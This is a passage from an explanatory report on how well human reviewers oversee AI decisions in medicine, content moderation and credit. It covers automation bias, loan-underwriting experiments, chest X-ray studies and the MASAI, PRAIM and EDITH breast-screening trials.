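After adjusting for differences among patients and among endoscopists, Pedersen and colleagues found that the AI helped the inexperienced group while it was on. They found no significant difference between the first and last phases in either group, so there was no clear sign that the endoscopists had lost skill or learned anything lasting from the AI.

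The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. For the experienced group, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27%. A lasting loss of that size therefore looks unlikely in Norway, though the studies counted different growths.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect might disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. If endoscopists carry that habit into unassisted examinations, the problem would be closer to fading attention than to a lost ability to recognize polyps, and they could presumably recover from it faster.

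The Norwegian endoscopists had also performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. Neither study covers people who learn a job with the machine already in place. A new credit analyst who has only reviewed a model's refusals has no earlier skill to lose, and researchers could not compare her work before and after the model was introduced.

### Moderators and credit analysts

Evidence about the other two jobs is more limited. *Power Echoes* (2026), a paper on bias in content moderation, cites earlier research in which moderators relied too much on algorithmic suggestions and heavy workloads impaired their attention. More detailed evidence comes from people doing similar tasks.

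The study closest to moderation is a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. Participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. The effort finding could easily apply to moderators. If moderators can confirm a removal with one click but must choose a policy and write a reason to restore the post, they have a small incentive to agree with each removal, and a quota makes it larger. But the participants had neither the quotas nor the months of practice that professional moderators have, so the size of the effect could be quite different for moderators.

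The nearest comparison for credit decisions is hiring. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* found that when people used an AI system to preselect job candidates, the quality of their decisions depended on how intensively they verified its output. A credit analyst also has a score and a file of supporting documents, and can save time by reading only the score. But a recruiter compares candidates with one another, while an analyst usually decides whether one applicant will repay. The experiment supports Colorado's insistence that reviewers look at the underlying evidence, but a lender can't use it to determine how often its own analysts catch errors.

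### Experience, training and confidence scores

Experience protects reviewers, but unevenly. In Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists correctly graded more than twice as many wrongly labelled mammograms as inexperienced ones did. Even so, the Radiological Society of North America's *AI bias may impair accuracy* quotes Dratsch as surprised that the wrong suggestions affected the very experienced radiologists at all. In the knee study, the AI misled each sports medicine expert about 1.6 times in 200 scans, compared with 4.5 times for each clinician without that training. The AI also helped the experts less, correcting about four mistakes for each of them and 36 for each of the others.

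Experience protected reviewers most clearly in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable with or without the AI. But each percentage is based on only 30 readings, and experience made no difference in the larger heart-sound trial.

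The evidence for training is weaker. Before the knee study began, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of right and wrong AI diagnoses and warned them not to depend on the system completely. The AI still misled them 132 times. Because every clinician had the training, we can't tell from the study whether it prevented further mistakes. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that reviews of the subject mostly recommend training and similar measures without reporting measured effects.

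The knee clinicians also saw a confidence score with each diagnosis. The researchers had calculated it from the AI's record on 2,273 earlier scans, so a score of 25% meant that the AI had been right about a quarter of the time when it gave a similar output. Without other information, such a diagnosis should be treated as probably wrong. Yet the AI misled the clinicians more often when its confidence was low, probably because these scans were difficult and the clinicians were less sure of their own judgement too. The study had no group that saw no scores, so we can't tell how many more mistakes the clinicians would have made without them.

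An accuracy score can also become outdated. The 96% in the heart-sound trial came from published results for a real AI, but it was badly wrong for the failing system participants used. If a hospital tells physicians how accurate its AI was at purchase and never updates the figure, it may encourage them to trust a system that has since deteriorated.

### From the laboratory to daily work

The machines in these experiments were wrong far more often than a deployer would normally accept. The error rate was 30% in the main part of Dratsch's study, 9% in the knee study and 50% across the heart-sound trial. Errors are usually rarer at work, so complacency and the prevalence effect should both lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of them than in the laboratory.

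Patients need not be worse off when reviewers catch a smaller share of errors, if the AI also makes fewer of them. In the knee study, reviewers caught 67% of the AI's errors, and the errors they missed left about 3% of diagnoses wrong. If the AI erred in 1% of cases and reviewers caught 30% of those errors, the missed errors would leave 0.7% of diagnoses wrong. But reviewers would then correct three cases in every 1,000 instead of about 60, so it would take fewer changes from correct diagnoses to wrong ones to cancel out the benefit of their review.

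People might be more careful when the stakes are higher. A wrong answer in a laboratory harms nobody, while a radiologist who misses a cancer may lose a patient and face a lawsuit. The hospital study by Evans and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that this is enough, because radiologists missed more cancers in routine work than in the special session. However, the study tested the effect of cancers being rare, not deference to a machine. It is less certain how strongly automation bias affects radiologists in everyday work, because measuring it would require knowing which of the AI's outputs were wrong. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, nevertheless consider human vigilance too unreliable to make medical AI safe.

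Slow or missing feedback is another problem. Reviewers could learn where a machine tends to fail only if they found out about the errors they missed. A radiologist may learn about a missed cancer a year or more later, when the patient develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. A moderator who wrongly confirms a removal may hear about it if the user takes the dispute further. A credit analyst who confirms a wrong refusal will usually never find out, because the applicant does not get the loan she would have repaid.

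## Whether reviewers' changes make decisions better

A reviewer who catches some of the machine's errors can still make decisions worse if she also changes many correct outputs. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment at a lender whose algorithm was already highly accurate. Only some of the loan evaluators could see the main factors behind its recommendations. In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that seeing the factors made evaluators' overrides more selective and more effective, but not much more frequent. They did best when they overrode recommendations whose stated reasons seemed inconsistent. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more who later defaulted, but excessive disagreement made decisions worse.

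### Green and Chen's loan experiments

Ben Green, the critic of human oversight policies, has also tested how people use risk scores. Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* describes a March 2019 experiment in which 732 people hired online each estimated the chance of default on 40 real loans. They saw the same seven facts about each loan that the model used, including the borrower's income and credit score, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

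Some participants worked without the model. The others saw its prediction in one of five ways: by itself, as a pre-filled answer, with an explanation, after making their own estimate, or with the loan's true outcome revealed afterwards. All but the last reliably made predictions more accurate than working without the model. People who answered first and then revised did best. Answering first had not helped in the heart-sound trial, perhaps because the AI there was failing.

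Participants could not judge their own accuracy or the model's in any condition, and they did not rely on the model more when it performed better. They probably improved by moving their predictions towards the model's better ones, not by spotting its mistakes. They also had no information that the model lacked, so the experiment doesn't show how a credit analyst with an applicant's pay slips would perform. The sample contained only granted loans, because nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid, but mandated reviewers in consumer credit mostly see refusals.

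A later experiment by Green and Chen, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), separated predicting a risk from deciding what to do about it. Its 2,140 participants, again laypeople, made simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk score made them more cautious at every level of perceived risk, and they granted 8.3% less aid. If the score had only improved their predictions, two people who both estimated a 20% risk of default would have been equally willing to lend, whether or not they had seen the score.

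A government loan programme is meant to help people on low incomes as well as avoid defaults. The participants predicted more accurately but also shifted the balance between those aims without being told to. Whether the cut was a mistake depends on how much the government values the aid, which predictive accuracy doesn't measure. Officials might behave differently, though Green and Chen cite research that found financial professionals even more prone than laypeople to loss aversion and to being swayed by how a choice is presented.

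### Lenders who know their customers

The usual argument for letting people override a model is that they know things it doesn't. In *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta tested this with 428 companies that let business customers pay later. The companies relied on credit limits recommended by Credit2B, a firm whose neural network predicts late payment. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. On 30 November 2018, a random half of the companies got a slider to raise or lower each limit to reflect their "expertise and private information".

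Companies with the slider increased their departures from the recommendations by 18% more than the control group. They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more overall. Over the next two months, payment defaults fell 13% more in their portfolios than in the control group's. Their customers' average credit score, calculated by another company, rose two to three points more.

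The improvement came mainly from private firms without social media accounts, about which a model is likely to have the least data. The slider made no clear difference to defaults among listed companies or private firms on social media. Lenders were also more likely to have written comments about the customers for whom they departed furthest from the model. Both findings suggest that lenders were using knowledge and not just hunches.

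But where several lenders competed for the same customer, the slider made payment performance worse. The model predicted only late payment, while the lenders also wanted sales. Companies with the slider saw a much larger rise in sales orders, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business.

The experiment has important limits. Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and Costello and colleagues did not preregister their subgroup comparisons. The control group could also depart from the model somewhat, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, rather than people with a machine. Above all, a supplier deals directly with its customers, while an analyst reviewing a consumer loan has usually never met the applicant.

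Two other studies support the idea that people help when they have information the algorithm lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used "soft" information, such as impressions that don't fit into a database, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined child-welfare call workers who were sometimes shown miscalculated risk scores. The workers were more likely to override a score when it was badly wrong, because they drew on other information about the case.

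### Discretion, defaults and discrimination

*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which algorithmic underwriting (deciding whether and on what terms to lend) earned 10.2% higher profits per loan than human underwriting, with default rates 6.8% lower. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex ones, people did much worse, while the algorithm's results stayed fairly stable.

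This finding weakens the case for letting software handle the easy cases and sending the hard ones to a person. A complicated application may give the underwriter more to weigh without giving her any information the algorithm lacks. The gap was also wider at points where underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. However, the experiment compared two ways of making the original decision. An analyst who reconsiders a refusal with new documents has a different job, and could do better.

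Lenders also worry that discretion will bring back discrimination. The slides for *Rise of the Machines* cite three earlier studies, by Fuster, Bartlett, D'Acunto and their colleagues, as evidence that automated lending reduces discrimination. But an automated system can still treat groups unequally if it learns from past decisions that treated them unequally.

Studies differ on how human involvement affects bias. In a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (2025, *1 + 1 > 2?*) found that evaluators' decisions became more accurate and less biased by gender when the evaluators had both a lot of information about applicants and explanations from the machine. Lu and Zhang suggest that this combination made evaluators rethink their judgements. Green and Chen found that the score in their simulated pretrial decisions increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%.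 They could not measure racial bias in their 2019 loan experiment because the loan data did not record race.

Human review can make decisions more accurate but less equal between groups. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 20 loan applicants from each of two groups, and reviewers correct 12 of the refusals in one group but only four in the other. Wrong refusals fall from 40 to 24, and nobody is worse off than under the model alone, but the second group now has twice as many wrong refusals as the first. A lender that tracked only its total error rate would count the review as a success and miss this disparity.

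Reviewers' discretion can therefore supply missing information in some settings and bring back inconsistency in others. Costello's suppliers dealt directly with their customers, and their changes helped most where the model probably had little data. The car-loan underwriters seem to have had less to add, and sometimes had reasons to approve loans they should have refused. A consumer lender would need to know which group its own analysts resemble. None of these studies measured racial disparities in human reviews of automated consumer-loan refusals, so it is still unclear how far such reviews reduce or increase discrimination.

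### Chest X-rays with and without AI

Radiologists often have information that an AI lacks, such as why the patient's doctor ordered the scan. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well radiologists combine this information with an AI's predictions in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a revision of their 2023 working paper. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each X-ray came on its own, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI had not seen the history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

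The researchers ran the experiment in three versions:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' X-rays once, with 15 patients in each of the four conditions.
- 33 radiologists read 60 patients' X-rays in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without AI and then again with it.

For each possible finding, the radiologist gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. Their main analysis covered two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

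The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their answers moved closer to the AI's but did not become more accurate on average, and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average distance between their answers and the specialists' answer by 4%.

The average combines gains and losses that roughly cancel out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with confidence that a finding was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure, but it reduced accuracy among those who had confidently ruled out a finding, often correctly.

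To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source of evidence. In simplified form, their model is:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the finding were present than if it were absent. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would give the AI's evidence and their own judgement a weight of 1 each. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own judgement. The researchers call this underweighting of the AI's evidence *automation neglect*, the opposite of automation bias.

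Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an opacity, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI provides independent evidence that should multiply those odds by eight, raising them to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. With the estimated weights, her estimate would rise only to about 34%.

Radiologists also made a second mistake, which explains how the AI could do harm. They treated its prediction as independent of their own judgement, although both came partly from the same X-ray. If the prediction is based on a shadow that a radiologist has already taken into account, it may add nothing, and her estimate should stay at 20%. She would still raise it to about 34%. Giving the AI too little weight wastes good advice but does not by itself make radiologists less accurate, whereas counting the same evidence twice can move their estimates in the wrong direction. The researchers estimate that the AI's prediction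 pointed radiologists the wrong way in about 22.5% of assessments.

This helps reconcile the experiment with the automation bias in Dratsch's radiologists. A radiologist can give an AI too little weight on average and still follow it when she should have kept to her own view. Just telling radiologists to trust the AI more, or less, would probably fix one of these problems and worsen the other.

Agarwal and colleagues asked who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the AI nothing, and did the main calculation for airspace opacity. If missing a finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. This arrangement would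 reduce the harm from wrong decisions and save $4.90 per patient compared with having an unassisted radiologist read every case.

A radiologist who combined the evidence perfectly should see the AI's prediction in many more cases. The argument for assigning each case to either the AI or a radiologist therefore depends on how people actually behave, and better training could weaken it. It also depends on radiologists reading just as well when they know they are getting only the cases the AI found hard. A law that requires a physician to sign every report would rule out letting the AI decide alone.

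The AI in the experiment dates from 2019 and looks only at images. A newer model that also read the clinical history would remove some of the radiologist's advantage, but it is uncertain how she would weigh its advice. The newer evidence is mixed. In the knee study, clinicians using AI did better than clinicians or AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which Daniel Martin replicated other research on working with AI, this time with radiologists. Martin found that radiologists who better judged their own accuracy gained more from AI. But when Yu and colleagues reanalysed Agarwal's data in 2024, they found that experience did not reliably predict who would gain.

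### What reversals on appeal reveal

Content moderation has far more data on reviewers' changes, but the data are harder to interpret. Platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the decisions that users contested with them, but that rate does not measure how many of the reversals were right.

Suppose moderators review 1,000 appeals against removals and restore 300 posts. If 250 of those posts should have stayed up and 50 broke the rules, the moderators reduced the number of errors by 200. If 120 should have stayed up and 180 broke the rules, they increased it by 60. The reversal rate is 30% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the reviews improved decisions. A platform may also restore a post because the user supplied missing context, because its rules have changed, or because giving in is cheaper than arguing.

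Appealed cases are not a random sample of removals, so the figure also doesn't mean that 30% of all removals are wrong. Users are more likely to complain if they care about the post and think they have a good case. Complaint rates also differ by type of content. On Facebook, the rate for violent or graphic material was more than nine times the rate for spam. If Facebook removed equal numbers of each, at least 90% of the complaints would concern the violent or graphic material, and the overall reversal rate would be a very poor measure of how well Facebook handles spam.

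Appeals alone can't establish how many removals were wrong, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose users contest six in every 100 removals, about the rate at TikTok, and the platform correctly reverses 30% of those. Those reversals account for 1.8 wrongful removals per 100. If 1% of the uncontested removals are also wrong, the total is about 2.7 per 100. If 10% are wrong, it is 11.2. The reversal rate is 30% in both cases, and neither total includes harmful posts that the platform wrongly left up.

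The EU's independent dispute settlement bodies hear an even more selective group of cases, about one for every 3,000 complaints that the largest platforms decide themselves. People who go that far are probably unusually persistent, well informed or badly affected. Even if these bodies found for the user every time, we would learn almost nothing about the error rate among ordinary removals. Their decisions could still be useful for identifying a rule that moderators keep misreading.

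### When people and AI do better together

Individual experiments can produce opposite results because they use different tasks, people and machines. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

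People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. This second comparison varied greatly with the task and with who was better at it:

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
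| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the last two rows. When classifying pictures of birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that whether people can tell when to trust the AI depends on how good they are at the task themselves.

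Most mandated reviews resemble the experiments in which combining people and AI did worst. The reviewer chooses among set options, such as approving or refusing a loan, and the deployer often bought the software because it outperformed staff. But if the law doesn't let software decide alone, the right comparison for a hospital is between radiologists using AI and radiologists without it, and on that measure AI usually helps.

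The experiments also mostly measured accuracy, speed or quality, not whether the person affected felt fairly treated. Their results varied widely. The knee study, for example, does not fit the general pattern. A bank therefore can't tell from the averages whether its own reviewers help.

Studies of more capable AI show the same overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI alone. AI alone outperformed people mainly in decision tasks, while in creative work the two performed about equally.

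Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. The 2026 analysis found a clearer association, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that it may reflect other differences between the experiments. In most mandated reviews, the machine makes a complete decision and the reviewer then makes it again, so the work isn't divided this way.

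## Sharing the reading of mammograms between AI and radiologists

The most thorough trials of how much human review a decision needs come from breast screening. In many European programmes two radiologists already read every mammogram, so researchers could hand part of the work to AI and still have a radiologist look at every scan. Most of these trials involve *routing*, which means using the AI's score to decide whether a case gets no reviewer, one or several.

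### Double reading and consensus meetings

European programmes adopted double reading to catch more cancers. But, as *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) points out, it doubles the work on scans that are nearly all normal. European guidelines recommend double reading, and Germany's programme follows a binding national guideline. American rules require only one reader.

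*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German procedure. Two radiologists read each scan independently. If either finds it suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Among 461,818 women, 11.8% had scans sent to a conference but only 4.2% were recalled, so the conferences cleared nearly two in three of the cases they reviewed. Adding a second reader increases both the cancers found and the false alarms, and the conference removes many of the false alarms.

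*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011 to 2016 in which screening found only about 70% to 72% of cancers despite double reading. If two readers each independently missed 30% of cancers, together they would miss only 9%. Real programmes miss far more because two radiologists can overlook the same faint tumour, and some cancers can't be seen on the scan at all.

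AI might also settle disagreements between readers. The trade site MedImaging reports on a British study of 50,000 women in which AI performed about as well as human arbitrators. More scans went to arbitration, but the total workload fell.

### Computer-aided detection

Commercial software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, known as *computer-aided detection* (CAD), long predates the current AI systems. Vara, a Berlin company that sells AI for breast screening, traces it to the early 2000s. These tools marked areas for the radiologist without judging how suspicious each one was, and they marked too many harmless ones. In the United States, payment rules that added a fee for using CAD helped it spread, but later studies of everyday practice found little benefit.

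Suppose a tool marks harmless features on the scans of 40% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, six of whom have cancer, the radiologist must dismiss the marks on about 398 healthy women's scans to benefit from the marks on the six with cancer. If she takes the marks seriously, she recalls more healthy women, and if she gets used to dismissing them, she may dismiss one that points to a cancer. A fee for using the software is the same in either case.

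### How the MASAI trial assigned readers

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a different use of AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that four screening sites enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Only 172 opted out. After each woman's scan, a computer randomly assigned her images to standard double reading or to reading with AI.

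In the AI group, commercial software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. The score determined how many radiologists read it:

| Risk score | Radiologists | AI information available to them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | Score |
| 8 or 9 | One | Score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | Score, and marks on suspicious areas |

The radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only after reading the scan themselves. The software also flagged roughly the top 1% of scans as extra-high risk, and radiologists were to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In both groups, a reader could refer a difficult case to two radiologists for a joint decision. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so they could not choose the group they preferred.

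Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the score first to influence their reading, which might look like an invitation to automation bias. They wanted radiologists to be more alert when cancer was likely and less inclined to raise false alarms when it was not, a deliberate use of the prevalence effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that, in Norwegian data, the older version of a commercial AI model gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening detected. If that share held in MASAI, about one in 13 high-risk scans led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 1,100 of the others, so a radiologist working through the high-risk list would see cancer regularly.

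### What MASAI found

The first results covered the cancers found at screening. To learn what the radiologists had missed, researchers had to wait for *interval cancers*, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the interval cancer results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines results from both papers, with the numbers of interval cancers calculated from the published rates.

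| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no increase in false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%, which they narrowly did. The trial therefore supports the conclusion that radiologists using AI, with fewer readings, do not miss many more cancers than double reading does, but not that they miss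 fewer.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, which leaves 65 extra cancers in a group that should have had about as many as the other. Some may be due to chance. Others may be tumours that double reading would have found at the next screening, in which case the women gained from earlier treatment. The rest may be *overdiagnosed*, meaning they would never have caused harm. The higher share found at screening doesn't show which explanation is right, because an overdiagnosed cancer also counts as a success. Somewhat reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional cancers were invasive and that there was no increase in low-grade "in situ" cancers, the non-invasive kind most likely to be harmless.

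The radiologists also rejected much of the AI's advice, recalling only 38.9% of the women whose scans it had flagged as extra-high risk, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Without the radiologists' review, false alarms would have been far more common.

In the AI group, radiologists knew the risk score and could see the marks, and most scans had one reader instead of two. The trial can't separate the effects of these three differences from double reading. It also had no group in which one radiologist read without AI. MASAI is good evidence that most scans don't need a second radiologist if the first has this kind of help, but it gives no direct evidence on whether they need a radiologist at all, because no group had AI reading alone.

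The results might differ elsewhere, because all the women were screened in one region, with one make of scanner and one AI product, and 11 of the 16 radiologists each read more than 5,000 scans a year. The radiologists' performance may also have changed during the trial. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a smaller gain than the final one. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the AI and perhaps came to trust it more. Greater trust helped while the AI worked well, but it could do harm if the AI began to fail.

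### Germany's PRAIM study

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was more than four times as large as MASAI but not randomised. From July 2021 to February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites could choose for each scan whether to use Vara's AI. Two radiologists still read every scan, and a scan belonged to the AI group if at least one of them had used the AI.

The AI tagged more than half of the scans as "normal" and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judged one of those suspicious scans to be normal, the software showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The alert came after the radiologist's own reading, so it could not influence her first judgement.

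After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%, while recalls fell slightly. The unadjusted gap was much smaller, at 6.4 against 6.0. Some radiologists had used the AI software for scans tagged as normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software lacked a convenient zoom function. That moved cancers into the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for the AI's tag and for which radiologists read the scan, and several checks gave similar results, but the study can't rule out every other difference between the groups as a randomised trial could. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

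PRAIM is more useful than MASAI for judging what radiologists add when they read scans that AI tags as normal. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists sent 8,032 of the 154,891 scans tagged normal to a consensus conference. They recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers, or about 94 false alarms per cancer. If both readers spent 39 seconds on each scan, the average that Eisemann and colleagues measured for such scans, the reading took about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours per cancer.

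Those 20 women would presumably consider the radiologists' time well spent, but the same hours might save more lives if radiologists used them on suspicious scans or on women waiting for a diagnosis. The AI may also have missed cancers that the radiologists missed too, so the total it missed could be higher than 20.

The AI also tagged scans in the comparison group, but the radiologists there could not see the tags in their usual software. They found 25 cancers among 107,164 normal-tagged scans. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 instead of 20. Perhaps seeing the tag made them less careful (automation bias), or perhaps they tended to open the more worrying scans in their usual software. The numbers are small and the groups were not random, so the difference warrants investigation but does not establish automation bias. Still, it suggests that radiologists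 may be a weaker safeguard when they know the AI has already cleared a scan.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

A programme that has one radiologist read every scan can't cut readings by more than half, so larger reductions require AI to clear some scans alone. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if no radiologist had read the scans that AI tagged as normal in PRAIM, readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, while the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard double reading. Yao and Chae describe a similar calculation for 30,724 Norwegian scans, in which AI triage would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

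Both are calculations from scans that radiologists had already read. Like Agarwal and colleagues' proposal for chest X-rays, they assume that radiologists would read just as well without the easy scans. Radiologists might read better if a larger share of their scans showed cancer, but reading one difficult scan after another could also tire them.

In September 2026, Vara won European certification for its AI to report clearly normal screening mammograms with no radiologist reading them. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, this is the first such approval for breast screening. At least one radiologist must still read every other scan. Certification allows Vara to sell the system for this purpose, but national guidelines determine whether a screening programme may use it, and some forbid it. The Next Web also points out that Vara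 bases its case on the PRAIM study, which tested AI-supported double reading rather than AI alone.

Vara argues that radiologists are too scarce to read every scan twice when about 97% are normal. It relies on a monitoring system that tracks each site's equipment, recall rate and cancer detection rate, and returns the site to full human reading if the figures fall outside set limits. Vara presents this as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require. That interpretation is plausible, because the Act mostly requires that people be able to intervene, not that a person review each case.

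Monitoring of this kind would catch a sudden failure, such as the AI misreading images from a new scanner. A slow increase in missed cancers would be much harder to detect. In PRAIM, radiologists found about 17 cancers per 100,000 normal-tagged scans. A site that screens 20,000 women a year would have about 11,300 such scans, containing perhaps two cancers that a radiologist would have caught. If that number doubled, the site's detection rate would barely change. Checking a random sample of the cleared scans would not help much, because a sample of 1,000 would usually contain none of those cancers. The problem would probably show up only in interval cancers pooled across many sites, which take years to accumulate.

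Radiologists' organisations have supported trials of AI but want to keep experts in charge. In *RCR response to the DHSC's announcement of funding for EDITH*, the president of the Royal College of Radiologists called expert clinical oversight "essential" and warned that AI carries major risks. Two American radiologists, William Boonn and Woojin Kim, want AI to handle paperwork and leave the images to people. Blackstone (2026), a physician, replies in *AI Reads First* that cancers are missed in reading scans, not in paperwork. She is right about where the errors occur, but in the Swedish trial she relies on, a radiologist still read every scan.

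The best argument for keeping radiologists in the MASAI trial was that they dismissed so many false alarms. That argument doesn't apply to scans the AI would clear, because a woman won't be recalled if the AI clears her scan and no radiologist reads it. There are two other reasons to have a radiologist read those scans: she would catch a few cancers that the AI missed, and without her the AI might one day get worse without anyone noticing.

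Britain's new trial, EDITH, will not settle this. It began on 23 November 2026 and is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme*, lists three groups: one where AI replaces the second reader, one where AI sorts the scans, and one with standard double reading. Zhang (2026) reports for the news agency Xinhua, in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, that at least one radiologist will read every scan, and that the National Health Service will change its practice only if AI proves as safe and effective as the current method. EDITH will compare several AI products, though, and should show whether the Swedish results hold in a different health system.

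### Why routing is harder to test in credit and moderation

Screening programmes can test routing because they eventually get data on both false alarms and missed cancers. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and cancer registries record interval cancers in women who were not recalled. Neither depends on the radiologist's opinion of the scan. The programmes also have an established standard for comparison, an accepted way of counting errors, and enough women to measure rare events, for which the MASAI trial needed about 100,000 participants.

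The interval cancer rate is only a rough measure of review. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists could see signs of cancer in only 31% of cases, so a better reader would not obviously have caught most of these cancers at screening.

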